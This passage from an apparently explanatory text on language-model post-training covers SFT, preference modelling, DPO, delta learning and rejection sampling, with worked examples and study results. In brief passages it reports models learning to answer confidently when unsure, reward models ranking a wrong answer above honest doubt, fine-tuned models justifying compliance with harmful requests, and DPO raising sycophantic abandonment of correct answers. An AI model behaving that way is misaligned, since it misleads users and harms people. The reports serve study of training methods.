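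However, raters who compare chat responses may be rewarding style. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the LIMA examples and, separately, on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA model solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test and the mathematics model 46.5%, yet GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the LIMA model's responses 84.4% of the time. When they increased the number of task examples, formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling.

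Later work has tried to say what "superficial" means. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) counts as superficial whatever a base model can gain from a change to its output layer alone. That was enough for safety and for avoiding toxic language, but it left a gap in mathematics and truthfulness. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, object that knowledge need not sit where a change to the last layer can reach it. They measure information instead. The complexity of a task at performance δ, given a model with parameters θ, is the length of the shortest program that uses the model and scores at least δ:

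C(T_δ | θ) = min {length(P) : score(P with θ) ≥ δ}

The hypothesis then says that many tasks need a very long program without the model and a short one with it. Nobody can compute the minimum length, but any working program gives an upper limit. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised accuracy on GSM8K to 72.2%; without such a program, none of the three models tested got above 29.6%. The Olmo 3 checkpoint came from the end of the first training stage, so the instruction data in its mid-training cannot explain the result. At such short lengths, the best programs were mostly compressed prompts, and fine-tuning data did better only at greater lengths. A program of 151 kilobytes reached 78.4%, and much larger ones hardly improved on that.

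This version of the claim is well supported for the tasks they tried, but it is weaker than the original. If getting a good score takes little added information, accuracy can still keep rising with more examples, as Raghavendra and colleagues found. This version also doesn't separate format from ability. The two are hard to separate in reasoning, because writing out attempts is both a format and how the model does the calculation. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics solutions by a larger model, either with or without the long passage of trial and error that preceded each final solution. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 14.7% to 66.0% with those passages and to only 17.0% without them.

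Other evidence is mixed. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which fine-tuning on ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved reasoning, and others in which SFT expanded the set of problems a model could solve given many attempts. The first result suggests that the model imitates the form of the examples, but imitating form does not easily explain the other results.

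### When demonstrators know more than the model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate demonstrators' answers even when those answers rely on facts the model hasn't learned. Suppose an SFT dataset asks for the birthdays of obscure people, and demonstrators who have looked them up always give the right date. The base model has learned none of these birthdays. It puts 80% of its probability on saying it is unsure and spreads the other 20% evenly over 365 dates, so its loss on each demonstration is ln(365 / 0.2) = 7.51. If training moves all the probability onto the dates, still evenly, the loss falls to ln 365 = 5.90. The model still hasn't learned any birthdays, but it now answers every question with a date, and on average 364 in 365 of its answers are wrong.

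When demonstrations state dates that the model has not learned, memorising one date lowers the loss on only that demonstration. Answering without expressing doubt lowers the loss on all of them, and this carries over to questions about people who are not in the fine-tuning data. Conversely, a demonstrator who writes "I don't know" where the model has learned the answer trains it not to state facts it has learned. The right demonstration depends on what the model has already learned, which the demonstrator usually cannot see.

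In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) tested this with factual questions that the model had to answer from memory. They varied the share of fine-tuning examples that contained facts new to the model. The model learned those examples much more slowly than the ones that matched what it already knew, and as it learned them, its tendency to state falsehoods about other things rose linearly. A short fine-tuning run may therefore avoid much of the damage, because it ends before the model has fitted the unfamiliar examples.

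*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes two findings that help explain the effect. In one, fine-tuned models answered unfamiliar questions the way the fine-tuning data had answered such questions, as expected from the birthday example. In the other, learning new facts made the names in those answers more probable even in unrelated contexts, which is a different mechanism because the model overuses particular answers instead of guessing in general. The paper notes that most of this evidence comes from questions answered from memory, with different types of knowledge mixed together in training.

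Fine-tuning on facts the model already tends to get right avoids part of the problem. *Gradual Learning* (2024) reports that this gave better test accuracy than fine-tuning on all the data. New facts can still be useful, though. Raghavendra and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B about 100 news events from after its training data ended. The model used them better if it had first been fine-tuned on multi-step questions.

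### Errors that compound

In SFT, the model predicts each token of a response from the demonstrator's earlier tokens, but in use it predicts from the tokens it has generated itself. Suppose it begins the worked solution correctly with "17 × 20 = 340" but then wrongly writes "17 × 4 = 58". If no demonstration contained a mistake, none showed what to do after one, so the most natural continuation in their style is to add 340 and 58 and give 398.

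Researchers in imitation learning, which trains robots and other agents on expert examples, have long studied how one error leads to others. Suppose a model gets 1 token in 1,000 wrong as long as the text so far resembles a demonstration. If it recovers immediately from every error, a 200-token response will contain 0.2 errors on average. If it never recovers, every token after the first error is wrong, and the average is about 19. At 400 tokens, the averages are 0.4 and 71. Doubling the length therefore doubles the errors if the model recovers and nearly quadruples them if it doesn't. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes this roughly quadratic growth to the learner's inability to recover.

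The standard remedy is DAgger, short for data aggregation. As *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes it, the trained policy acts, an expert labels the correct action in each situation the policy reached, and the developers add these labels to the data and retrain. In the example, an expert would see "17 × 4 = 58" and write the correction. The situations in the added data are therefore on-policy, while the expert still supplies the answers.

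It is less clear how much compounding errors affect language models. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with length when actions are continuous quantities, such as the forces a robot applies. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) reports that compounding appears more benign when actions are discrete, as tokens are. It credits Foster and colleagues, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), with showing that changing the loss can remove the harmful dependence on length.

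Cross-entropy over whole responses shows how this is possible. If the forward KL from the demonstrators to the model is d for the complete response, the probability of any outcome, such as a wrong final answer, differs between them by at most √(d/2), regardless of the response's length. When d is 0.02, the difference is at most 10 percentage points. But d is a sum over tokens, so it grows with length if the divergence per token stays fixed. The bound also applies only to prompts like those in the training data.

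Demonstrations can also show how to recover from mistakes. Yu and colleagues cite work suggesting that models learn to check and backtrack when trained on solutions that keep their erroneous steps. They also cite work in which models trained only on the shortest correct paths never learned to backtrack. The long solutions in Ren and colleagues' data contain false starts and corrections, which may partly explain why those solutions helped so much.

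### Does imitation generalise?

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) make the most direct case against imitation in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an expression equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, training used compass directions and the test used "left" and "right". The prompt always stated the current rule. Starting from a checkpoint that had already had some SFT, the team continued training with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, with equal computation for each. The figures are accuracies under the changed rule, measured per game for cards and per step for navigation.

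| Task | Shared start | After reinforcement learning | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, as images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The collapse after SFT is striking, although reinforcement learning added only about three points on the card game. Reinforcement learning also depended on SFT. Without it, the base model rambled and every reinforcement learning run on the card game failed.

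Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, traced much of the collapse to the prompts. They reproduced the drop in success under changed rules in the card game and in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They then gave models a prompt with new names for the moves but scored the output by the old names. Success for Qwen2.5-7B returned to 93%, so the model could still play but was using the old names despite the instruction. The instruction had been identical in every training example, so the model could reduce the loss without using it. The remedy was to vary the names during training.

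| Training | Sokoban, renamed moves | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, face cards as 11, 12, 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Answers, varied prompts | 0.84–0.92 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Reasoning | 0.22–0.80 | 0.28 | 0.86 |
| Reasoning, varied prompts | 0.97–1.00 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.55–0.76 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Varied prompts solved the renaming problem but barely helped on Chu and colleagues' card test, where demonstrations with reasoning were what improved performance. In that test, the model must both read a new rule and calculate with numbers above 10, which never appeared in training. The comparison with reinforcement learning is complicated by the source of the reasoning demonstrations, which came from another model that Lin and colleagues had already trained on each task by reinforcement learning.

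Training length also matters, but studies disagree on whether longer training helps or hurts. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) tracked the card game checkpoint by checkpoint. Accuracy under the changed rule peaked early in SFT and then fell, while accuracy under the training rule kept rising. Reinforcement learning recovered some of the loss but generally did not pass the early peak. They point out that many hands have several correct solutions, and that cross-entropy lowers the probability of all those missing from the data, as it did for B in the example. However, finding the early peak requires test scores under the changed rule, which a developer would not normally have.

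Ren and colleagues found the opposite order. After one pass through their mathematics data, performance in other subjects had improved little or fallen, but over eight passes it recovered and rose above the starting level. Qwen3-14B-Base's score rose from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions and from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming. Training on human-written solutions to the same problems, which were often short and missing steps, lowered both scores. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained little or nothing and kept writing very long responses.

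Yu and colleagues suggest that different test tasks may explain the conflict. A test rule that contradicts the training rule does penalise close fitting in a way that science questions do not. But Jin and colleagues also saw a decline on general tests, from an average of 55.3 to 51.1, after fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on long reasoning. Model strength may therefore explain part of the conflict. Transfer can also be harmful. Ren and colleagues' models became more likely to comply with harmful requests, often after producing reasoning that justified doing so.

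*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that comparisons often also differ in the amount of data, giving SFT one correct response per question while reinforcement learning uses many. In the paper's runs on mathematics, reinforcement learning used eight responses per question and raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on general reasoning tests from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one response per question scored lower. SFT came close when given as many correct responses as reinforcement learning had produced, about 39,000, and matched it when 98,000 incorrect responses were added. Incorrect responses may help because many of their steps are sound. SFT on the best mixture of data beat reinforcement learning, but 90% of that mixture came from the model that reinforcement learning had produced.

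Some of these averages also depend on how the model formats its answers. After SFT on one response per question from the stronger Qwen3-14B, the model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options. Random guessing would score higher, so the scoring software probably failed to find answers in the model's output.

Chu and colleagues' claim holds up only as a warning about narrow demonstrations. If every prompt states the same rule and the responses contain only answers, long SFT tends to make the model follow that rule even when a prompt states a different one. The later results rule out the broader claim that cross-entropy on demonstrations cannot produce skills that transfer, but they do not show that imitation could have found those skills by itself. Lin and colleagues' reasoning data and most of Hou and colleagues' best mixture came from reinforcement learning,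 and Ren and colleagues got similar results with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, which was also trained with reinforcement learning.

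## Preference modelling: comparisons as evidence of a hidden score

Pretraining and SFT both train a model to reproduce the responses in its data. Each preference example instead contains two responses to the same prompt and a record of which one a rater preferred. Neither response has to be good enough to copy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for training on such data. People often find it easier to judge between responses than to write a good one, and imitation reproduces common mistakes.

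Preference modelling treats each choice as evidence of a hidden score. To build the reward model, developers usually start from the SFT checkpoint and add a layer that outputs a single number.

### From choices to scores

The standard assumption goes back to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Each response has a positive strength, and raters choose between two responses in proportion to their strengths. If one has a strength of 4 and the other a strength of 1, raters pick the stronger one 80% of the time. Writing each strength as exp(r), where r is the score, gives

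P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), which turns any difference in scores into a probability. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gives to the rater's actual choice. If the rater preferred y_w to y_l, that is

L = −ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

This loss is cross-entropy again, but over two outcomes instead of a whole vocabulary. Suppose a fraction p of raters prefer one response, and its score is higher than the other's by d. The average loss is −p ln σ(d) − (1 − p) ln σ(−d), and its slope with respect to d is σ(d) − p. The loss is therefore lowest when σ(d) = p, or equivalently when d = ln [p / (1 − p)], the logarithm of the raters' odds.

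Suppose raters compare neighbouring pairs of the four responses to "What is 17 × 24?"

| Comparison | Share preferring the first | Odds | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (worked solution) over B ("408") | 80% | 4 to 1 | 1.39 |
| B ("408") over C ("418") | 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 0.41 |
| C ("418") over D ("I'm not sure") | 75% | 3 to 1 | 1.10 |

If D has a score of 0, then C has 1.10, B has 1.50 and A has 2.89. The scores also predict the results of comparisons that nobody made. Because the odds multiply, A should beat C by 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. If raters preferred A to C only 70% of the time, no set of scores could fit all the data exactly.

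Setting D to 0 was arbitrary, since adding 5 to all four scores would leave every prediction unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the policy that best trades off score against a KL penalty. A score of 2.89 on this prompt and 1.00 on a request for a poem therefore don't show that the answer to this prompt was better. Developers often shift the scores so that their average is zero, which here gives 1.52, 0.13, −0.27 and −1.37.

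Score differences also measure how consistently raters choose, which can be a poor guide to how much better a response is. If every rater prefers one of two responses for its slightly neater layout, widening the gap between their scores always lowers the loss further. In the example, the smallest score difference is between the right answer, B, and the wrong one, C. The honest "I'm not sure" scores lowest, perhaps because raters who don't check the multiplication find any definite answer more useful. A reward model that fits these choices perfectly scores "418" above an admission of doubt, and a policy trained to maximise the score would learn the same ranking.

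### How far raters agree

The Bradley-Terry model allows for disagreement. If 80% of raters prefer A to B, two raters picked at random agree only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Measured agreement is often close to that. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time on average, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Agreement was higher on law and science than on the arts and daily life. The paper treats 71.4% as a practical ceiling on the accuracy of a model trained on these labels, but a model can exceed it. With an 80/20 split, a model that always predicts A agrees with 80% of the raters, more than the 68% agreement between raters.

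People also disagree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of them. The figure was 73.9% where they had originally found one response much better and 58.6% where they had found it slightly better. The sample is small, but one would expect this pattern if close comparisons are noisy.

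*TaP* (2025) found higher agreement on 300 pairs, with nearly 80% between people and over 90% between language models acting as raters. But models can agree on wrong labels because they can share a bias. For instance, *Olmo 3* reports that model judges tend to prefer longer responses.

None of these figures shows whether a single hidden score exists. A 60/40 split could mean that every rater hesitates between the two responses, in which case one score describes all the raters, or that 60% of raters always prefer one response and 40% always prefer the other. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which collected many ratings for each response to open-ended questions, found that reward models' scores tracked human ratings less closely on responses that people disagreed about.

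### Hidden disagreement

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is or which instructions they were following. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses X, Y, Z, from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X. X then beats both Y and Z 60% of the time, and Y always beats Z. The table shows the results of fitting scores to equal numbers of comparisons of each pair.

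| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average win rate against the other two | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Fitted score | 1.24 | 1.55 | 0 |

The fitted scores rank Y first and give it a 58% chance of beating X, although 60% of raters prefer X. This happens because the slope of the loss is zero at its minimum, which requires each response's predicted win rates to add up to the same total as its actual win rates. A higher score raises a response's predicted win rate against every rival, so the order of the scores matches the order of the average win rates. Ranking by average win rate is a voting rule called the Borda count, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that preference learning follows it whenever the data cover all pairs equally.

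The order of X and Y therefore depends on which other responses are in the data. No rater thinks Z is the best of the three, yet removing it would put X ahead of Y by 0.41 in the fitted score. The rule also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who like X best claimed to rank Y last, the average win rates would be 0.6 for X, 0.4 for Y and 0.5 for Z, and X would come first.

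Y may well be the better choice here, since nobody ranks it last and 40% of raters rank X last. But the Borda count can also rank a mild majority preference above a strong minority need. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions assistant whose mostly well-off users would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Suppose that including the information lowers the benefit by one unit for 80% of users and raises it by ten units for the other 20%. Including it then raises the average benefit by 1.2 units per user, but raters prefer the answer without it by 4 to 1, and that answer also gets the higher fitted score.

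Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank responses correctly by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, because a choice shows which response a rater prefers but not how strongly. If people instead gave numerical ratings that reflected their true benefit, ordinary regression would recover the average. The paper also shows that the fitted scores rank responses correctly by average benefit when hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every response.

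Their proof assumes that a rater always makes the same choice in a given context. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) instead assumes that each user follows a separate Bradley-Terry model, so users with stronger preferences choose more consistently. This assumption makes the possible loss of average benefit much smaller, but the single fitted score still describes what the paper calls a "mythical user".

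Siththaranjan and colleagues propose detecting hidden disagreement by having the reward model predict a range of scores for each response. They tested this on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the method, the text of the conversations explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the two combined.

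### Direct preference optimisation

Developers usually fit a reward model in order to train a policy against it, with a penalty of β times the KL divergence from a reference model. The policy that does best under that penalty is π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rafailov and colleagues solve this for the score:

r(x, y) = β ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β ln Z(x)

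Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences within a prompt, so it cancels. Substituting the formula into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

L = −ln σ(β ln [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β ln [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

DPO uses the same data and form of loss as reward modelling, but it trains the policy itself. This makes it hard to classify, because it fits a score to comparisons but produces a model that answers prompts. A response's score is β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. Replacing the reference model would therefore change every score, even if the policy stayed the same.

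With the example model as the reference and β = 1, the comparisons lead to this target:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Score | 2.89 | 1.50 | 1.10 | 0 |
| Target probability | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

The reference model gives B three times the probability of A, but raters prefer A to B by 4 to 1. Multiplying these odds gives a target that favours A by 4 to 3. Accuracy rises from 40% to 66%, but the answer "I'm not sure" nearly disappears. Halving β squares the raters' odds, which raises the probability of A to 0.75 and lowers that of C to 0.10.

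This target assumes that the data show how raters split on each pair, but many datasets contain only one verdict per pair. If A wins its only comparison with B, the loss keeps falling as the ratio of A's probability to B's grows, and the exact target gives B no probability, whatever the value of β. In practice, the gradient shrinks as this ratio grows, and training stops before reaching the target. The Olmo 3 team made a single pass through its preference data and found that stopping early was important.

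### A difference without a level

Suppose the data contain only the comparison between A and B, with the same 80/20 split. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the probabilities of A and B are in a ratio of 4 to 3. Probabilities of 0.23 and 0.17 satisfy this, but so do 0.04 and 0.03, with the other 0.93 on "418". Both responses can therefore become less likely while the loss falls. In SFT, raising the probability of the demonstrated response always lowers the loss, so a demonstration determines the probability itself as well as the ratio.

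The same property lets a model learn from responses worse than its own. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) first tested this with an easily counted feature, the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 headings per response.

| Training | Average number of bold headings |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 3 | 4.4 |
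| SFT on responses with 2 | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model towards the number of headings in the examples. DPO moved it in the direction of the difference between the paired responses, but because the pairs didn't specify where to stop, it went far past both responses, until it was turning almost every word into a heading.

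They then applied the idea to general ability. Starting from Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter SFT checkpoint, which averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks, they ran DPO on pairs in which Qwen 2.5 3B (average 57.5) wrote every chosen response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B (average 45.8) wrote every rejected one. The trained model averaged 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original Tülu 3 preference data, for which much larger models wrote the responses and GPT-4o judged them. Even pairs from the 1.5B and 0.5B models raised the average to 59.3.

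Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, the student's performance rose with the gap in quality between the chosen and rejected responses, levelling off at a gap of about 0.55 on a five-point scale. But training the student to prefer the 72B model's responses to those of the 32B or 14B model made it worse than before. In those runs, the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected responses fell. Geng and colleagues suggest that this fall does most harm when even the rejected responses are much better than the student's own, because training then suppresses good behaviour.

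They also prove a version of the result for logistic regression, a simple classifier whose accuracy depends on the angle between its parameter vector and the true one. Let α₀, α_c and α_r be the cosines of that angle for the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. Preferring the better teacher's labels can improve the student if

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ × (overlap between the student's errors and the difference in the teachers' errors)

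The left side is positive whenever one teacher is better than the other, even if the student is already better than both. With cosines of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, the left side is 0.072. Unrelated errors barely overlap when there are many parameters, so the right side is usually close to zero, and a run of the right length helps. But language models trained on similar text may share errors, in which case the inequality can fail.

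The Olmo 3 team turned to delta learning when imitation had stopped helping. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 70.3 on ten tests after SFT. Further SFT on responses from Qwen3 32B lowered the average to 64.5. When the team instead used those responses as the chosen ones in DPO, and responses from Qwen3 0.6B as the rejected ones, the average rose to 72.9. Pass@k on AIME problems also improved for values of k up to 32, so DPO did more than raise the probability of answers the model could already find. However, the score for following precise instructions fell from 79.7 to 75.2.

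For its non-reasoning model, the team also used pairs judged by GPT-4.1. Its first attempt drew mostly on strong models and did worse than older preference data. The team then included responses from weak models for each prompt and used the worst response as the rejected one. Larger models write longer responses, so for chat prompts the team kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens.

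Two models' responses differ in many ways besides length. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show that if the chosen and rejected models use some feature at rates p_c and p_r, a rule that checks only for that feature identifies the chosen response with accuracy ½ + ½|p_c − p_r|. If one model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the other in 30%, the rule is right 75% of the time, and collecting more pairs from the same two models does not change that. Training a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on data from many models raised its average score by 4.80 points, while data from fixed pairs of models lowered it by 0.14 on average. Geng and colleagues had found no such disadvantage with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, so the result may depend on the size of the trained model or on which models wrote the responses.

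The difference between chosen and rejected responses can also include traits that no single pair reveals. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often Olmo 3 7B abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. The rate rose from 12% to 32% in the DPO stage. Training on only the pairs from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B gave 35%, and swapping the chosen and rejected labels gave 0.6%.

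### Pairs with little contrast

If training follows the difference between the two responses in a pair, it should not change whatever they share. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Value Drifts* using the stances that models take on contested topics. They fine-tuned four base models, Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion parameters) and Qwen 3 (4 and 8 billion), on either WildChat or the synthetic instruction dataset Alpaca. They then trained the fine-tuned models on one of two common preference datasets, UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, using DPO, SimPO (a similar method without a reference model) or PPO (a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a separate reward model).

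At intervals during training, each model answered 550 questions five times, with 50 questions on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral towards the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%.

SFT changed stances early and by a lot. On immigration, training the 3-billion-parameter Llama on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, with most of the increase in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca raised it by only 0.01, but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. These shifts match the datasets, as 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

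Bhatia and colleagues conclude that ordinary preference data then cause little or no further change. This fits their UltraFeedback results for DPO, where no stance on the three topics shown moved by more than 0.13, but it is too strong for the other methods. On climate change, support rose by 0.20 with PPO and by 0.27 with SimPO, which is more than Alpaca's effect on immigration.

They attribute the small shifts to the datasets, where the chosen and rejected responses take similar stances and differ mainly in style. To test this explanation, they built 9,453 pairs in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive response was the chosen one, DPO raised the small Llama model's support on immigration by 0.53, SimPO raised it by 0.15, and PPO left it unchanged. When the opposing response was chosen instead, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards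 opposition. A wide contrast was therefore enough to change stances with DPO, but not with PPO at its usual settings. PPO changed stances more when the team weakened its KL penalty.

Google DeepMind researchers found a similar pattern in much larger models in 2026. They applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the production models, which had further training. The two versions of each model scored about the same on tests of unsafe responses, excessive refusals and cheating on a programming task. The researchers caution that this may not hold for other model families or later versions of Gemini. Their comparison also covers all the later training at once, so it does not isolate the effect of preference data.

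## Rejection sampling: the model's own filtered outputs as examples

Rejection sampling returns to imitation, except that a model writes its own examples. Developers sample several responses to each prompt, score them with an answer checker or a reward model, keep the correct or best ones, and fine-tune on those with the ordinary SFT loss. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the name to statistics. Statisticians sample from a distribution that is hard to draw from directly by drawing from a simpler one and discarding whatever fails a test. Researchers also call the method rejection fine-tuning (RFT) or reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT).

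The loss is the same as in SFT, but the target is now the sampling model itself, restricted to what the filter accepts. For a filter that only passes or fails each response,

target(y | x) = π(y | x) × accept(x, y) / p(x)

where accept is 1 or 0 and p(x) is the pass rate, the probability that a sampled response passes. The table applies this to the mid-trained model from the running example. The last row instead keeps the best of four samples, using the reward scores fitted in the previous section.

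| | A (worked 408) | B ("408") | C ("418") | D ("I'm not sure") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-trained model | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Keep every correct answer | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the best of four by score | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.00002 |

Filtering by answer raises the target's accuracy from 58% to 100%, but the ratio of A to B stays at 31 to 27. The checker accepts both, so filtering doesn't favor worked solutions over guesses. It also removes the honest "I'm not sure" along with the wrong answer. Selecting with the reward model does favor worked solutions, but it still lets "418" through in the 3% of cases where none of the four samples is right.

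The ideal responses now depend on the model that does the sampling, whereas with human demonstrations they were the same for any starting model. If the base model had written the responses, the target would be 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B. A response that the sampling model never produces cannot enter the target.

### How far the target can move

Best-of-n sampling generates n responses and returns the one with the highest score. It changes no parameters, but fine-tuning on its outputs makes their distribution the target. To see how far this lies from the original model, give each response a position u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of samples that score lower. A single sample is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, while the best of n has density n uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence, with the best-of-n distribution first, is the average of ln(n uⁿ⁻¹). Since the average of ln u under that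 density is −1/n, the result is

ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 4 this is 0.64 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Even for n = 1,000 it is only 5.91.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is an upper bound. It is accurate only when every individual response is improbable. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. The true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as the number of samples increases. In the running example, choosing the best of four responses by score gives a divergence of 0.57 nats from the mid-trained model. Keeping every correct answer gives −ln 0.58, or 0.54 nats, however many samples the developers draw.

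The bound applies to the target, not to the trained model. Several passes over a small set of accepted responses can move a model much further than the bound allows, because the model fits those particular strings.

### A policy gradient without negative examples

Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other follows the policy gradient, the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, show that for a given prompt, the first step of rejection fine-tuning has the same direction but is 1/p(x) times as large. Under the simplified update rule used earlier for SFT, fine-tuning on the accepted answers changes the unnormalised log-probabilities of A to D by 0.22, 0.20, −0.35 and −0.07. The policy gradient changes them by 0.13, 0.11, −0.20 and −0.04, each 0.58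 times as large. The probability of "418" falls even though the loss includes no wrong answers, because the probabilities must add up to 1.

This equivalence assumes unlimited fresh samples and a very small update. With few samples, explicit negative examples make a difference. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, samples a group of responses to each prompt, then raises the probability of those that score above the group's average and lowers that of the rest. For any feature of a response, such as a particular faulty shortcut, Abdulsalam and colleagues find that the direction of the push depends on

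(share of correct responses with the feature) − (share of incorrect responses with the feature)

Suppose four of eight responses are correct, and the shortcut appears in two of the correct ones and three of the incorrect ones. The shortcut's frequency among correct responses minus its frequency among incorrect ones is 0.50 − 0.75 = −0.25, so GRPO discourages it. Rejection fine-tuning trains on the four correct responses, two of which contain the shortcut. With unlimited fresh samples, rejection fine-tuning would still lower the shortcut's frequency from 62.5% to 50%, so the harm comes from training the model to copy small batches of responses.

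Abdulsalam and colleagues observed this in a small model trained to shorten strings of symbols by fixed rules, which let them check every step it wrote. They rewarded only the final symbol. With rejection fine-tuning, the model improved faster at first but then levelled off, and most of the shortcuts it invented broke the rules. With GRPO, it kept improving and increasingly used valid shortcuts. Both methods drew fresh samples from the current model, so stale data cannot explain the difference. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, found a related limit on multiple-choice questions. Training on correct answers did little to lower the likelihood of plausible wrong ones, whereas training on negative examples helped the model identify them.

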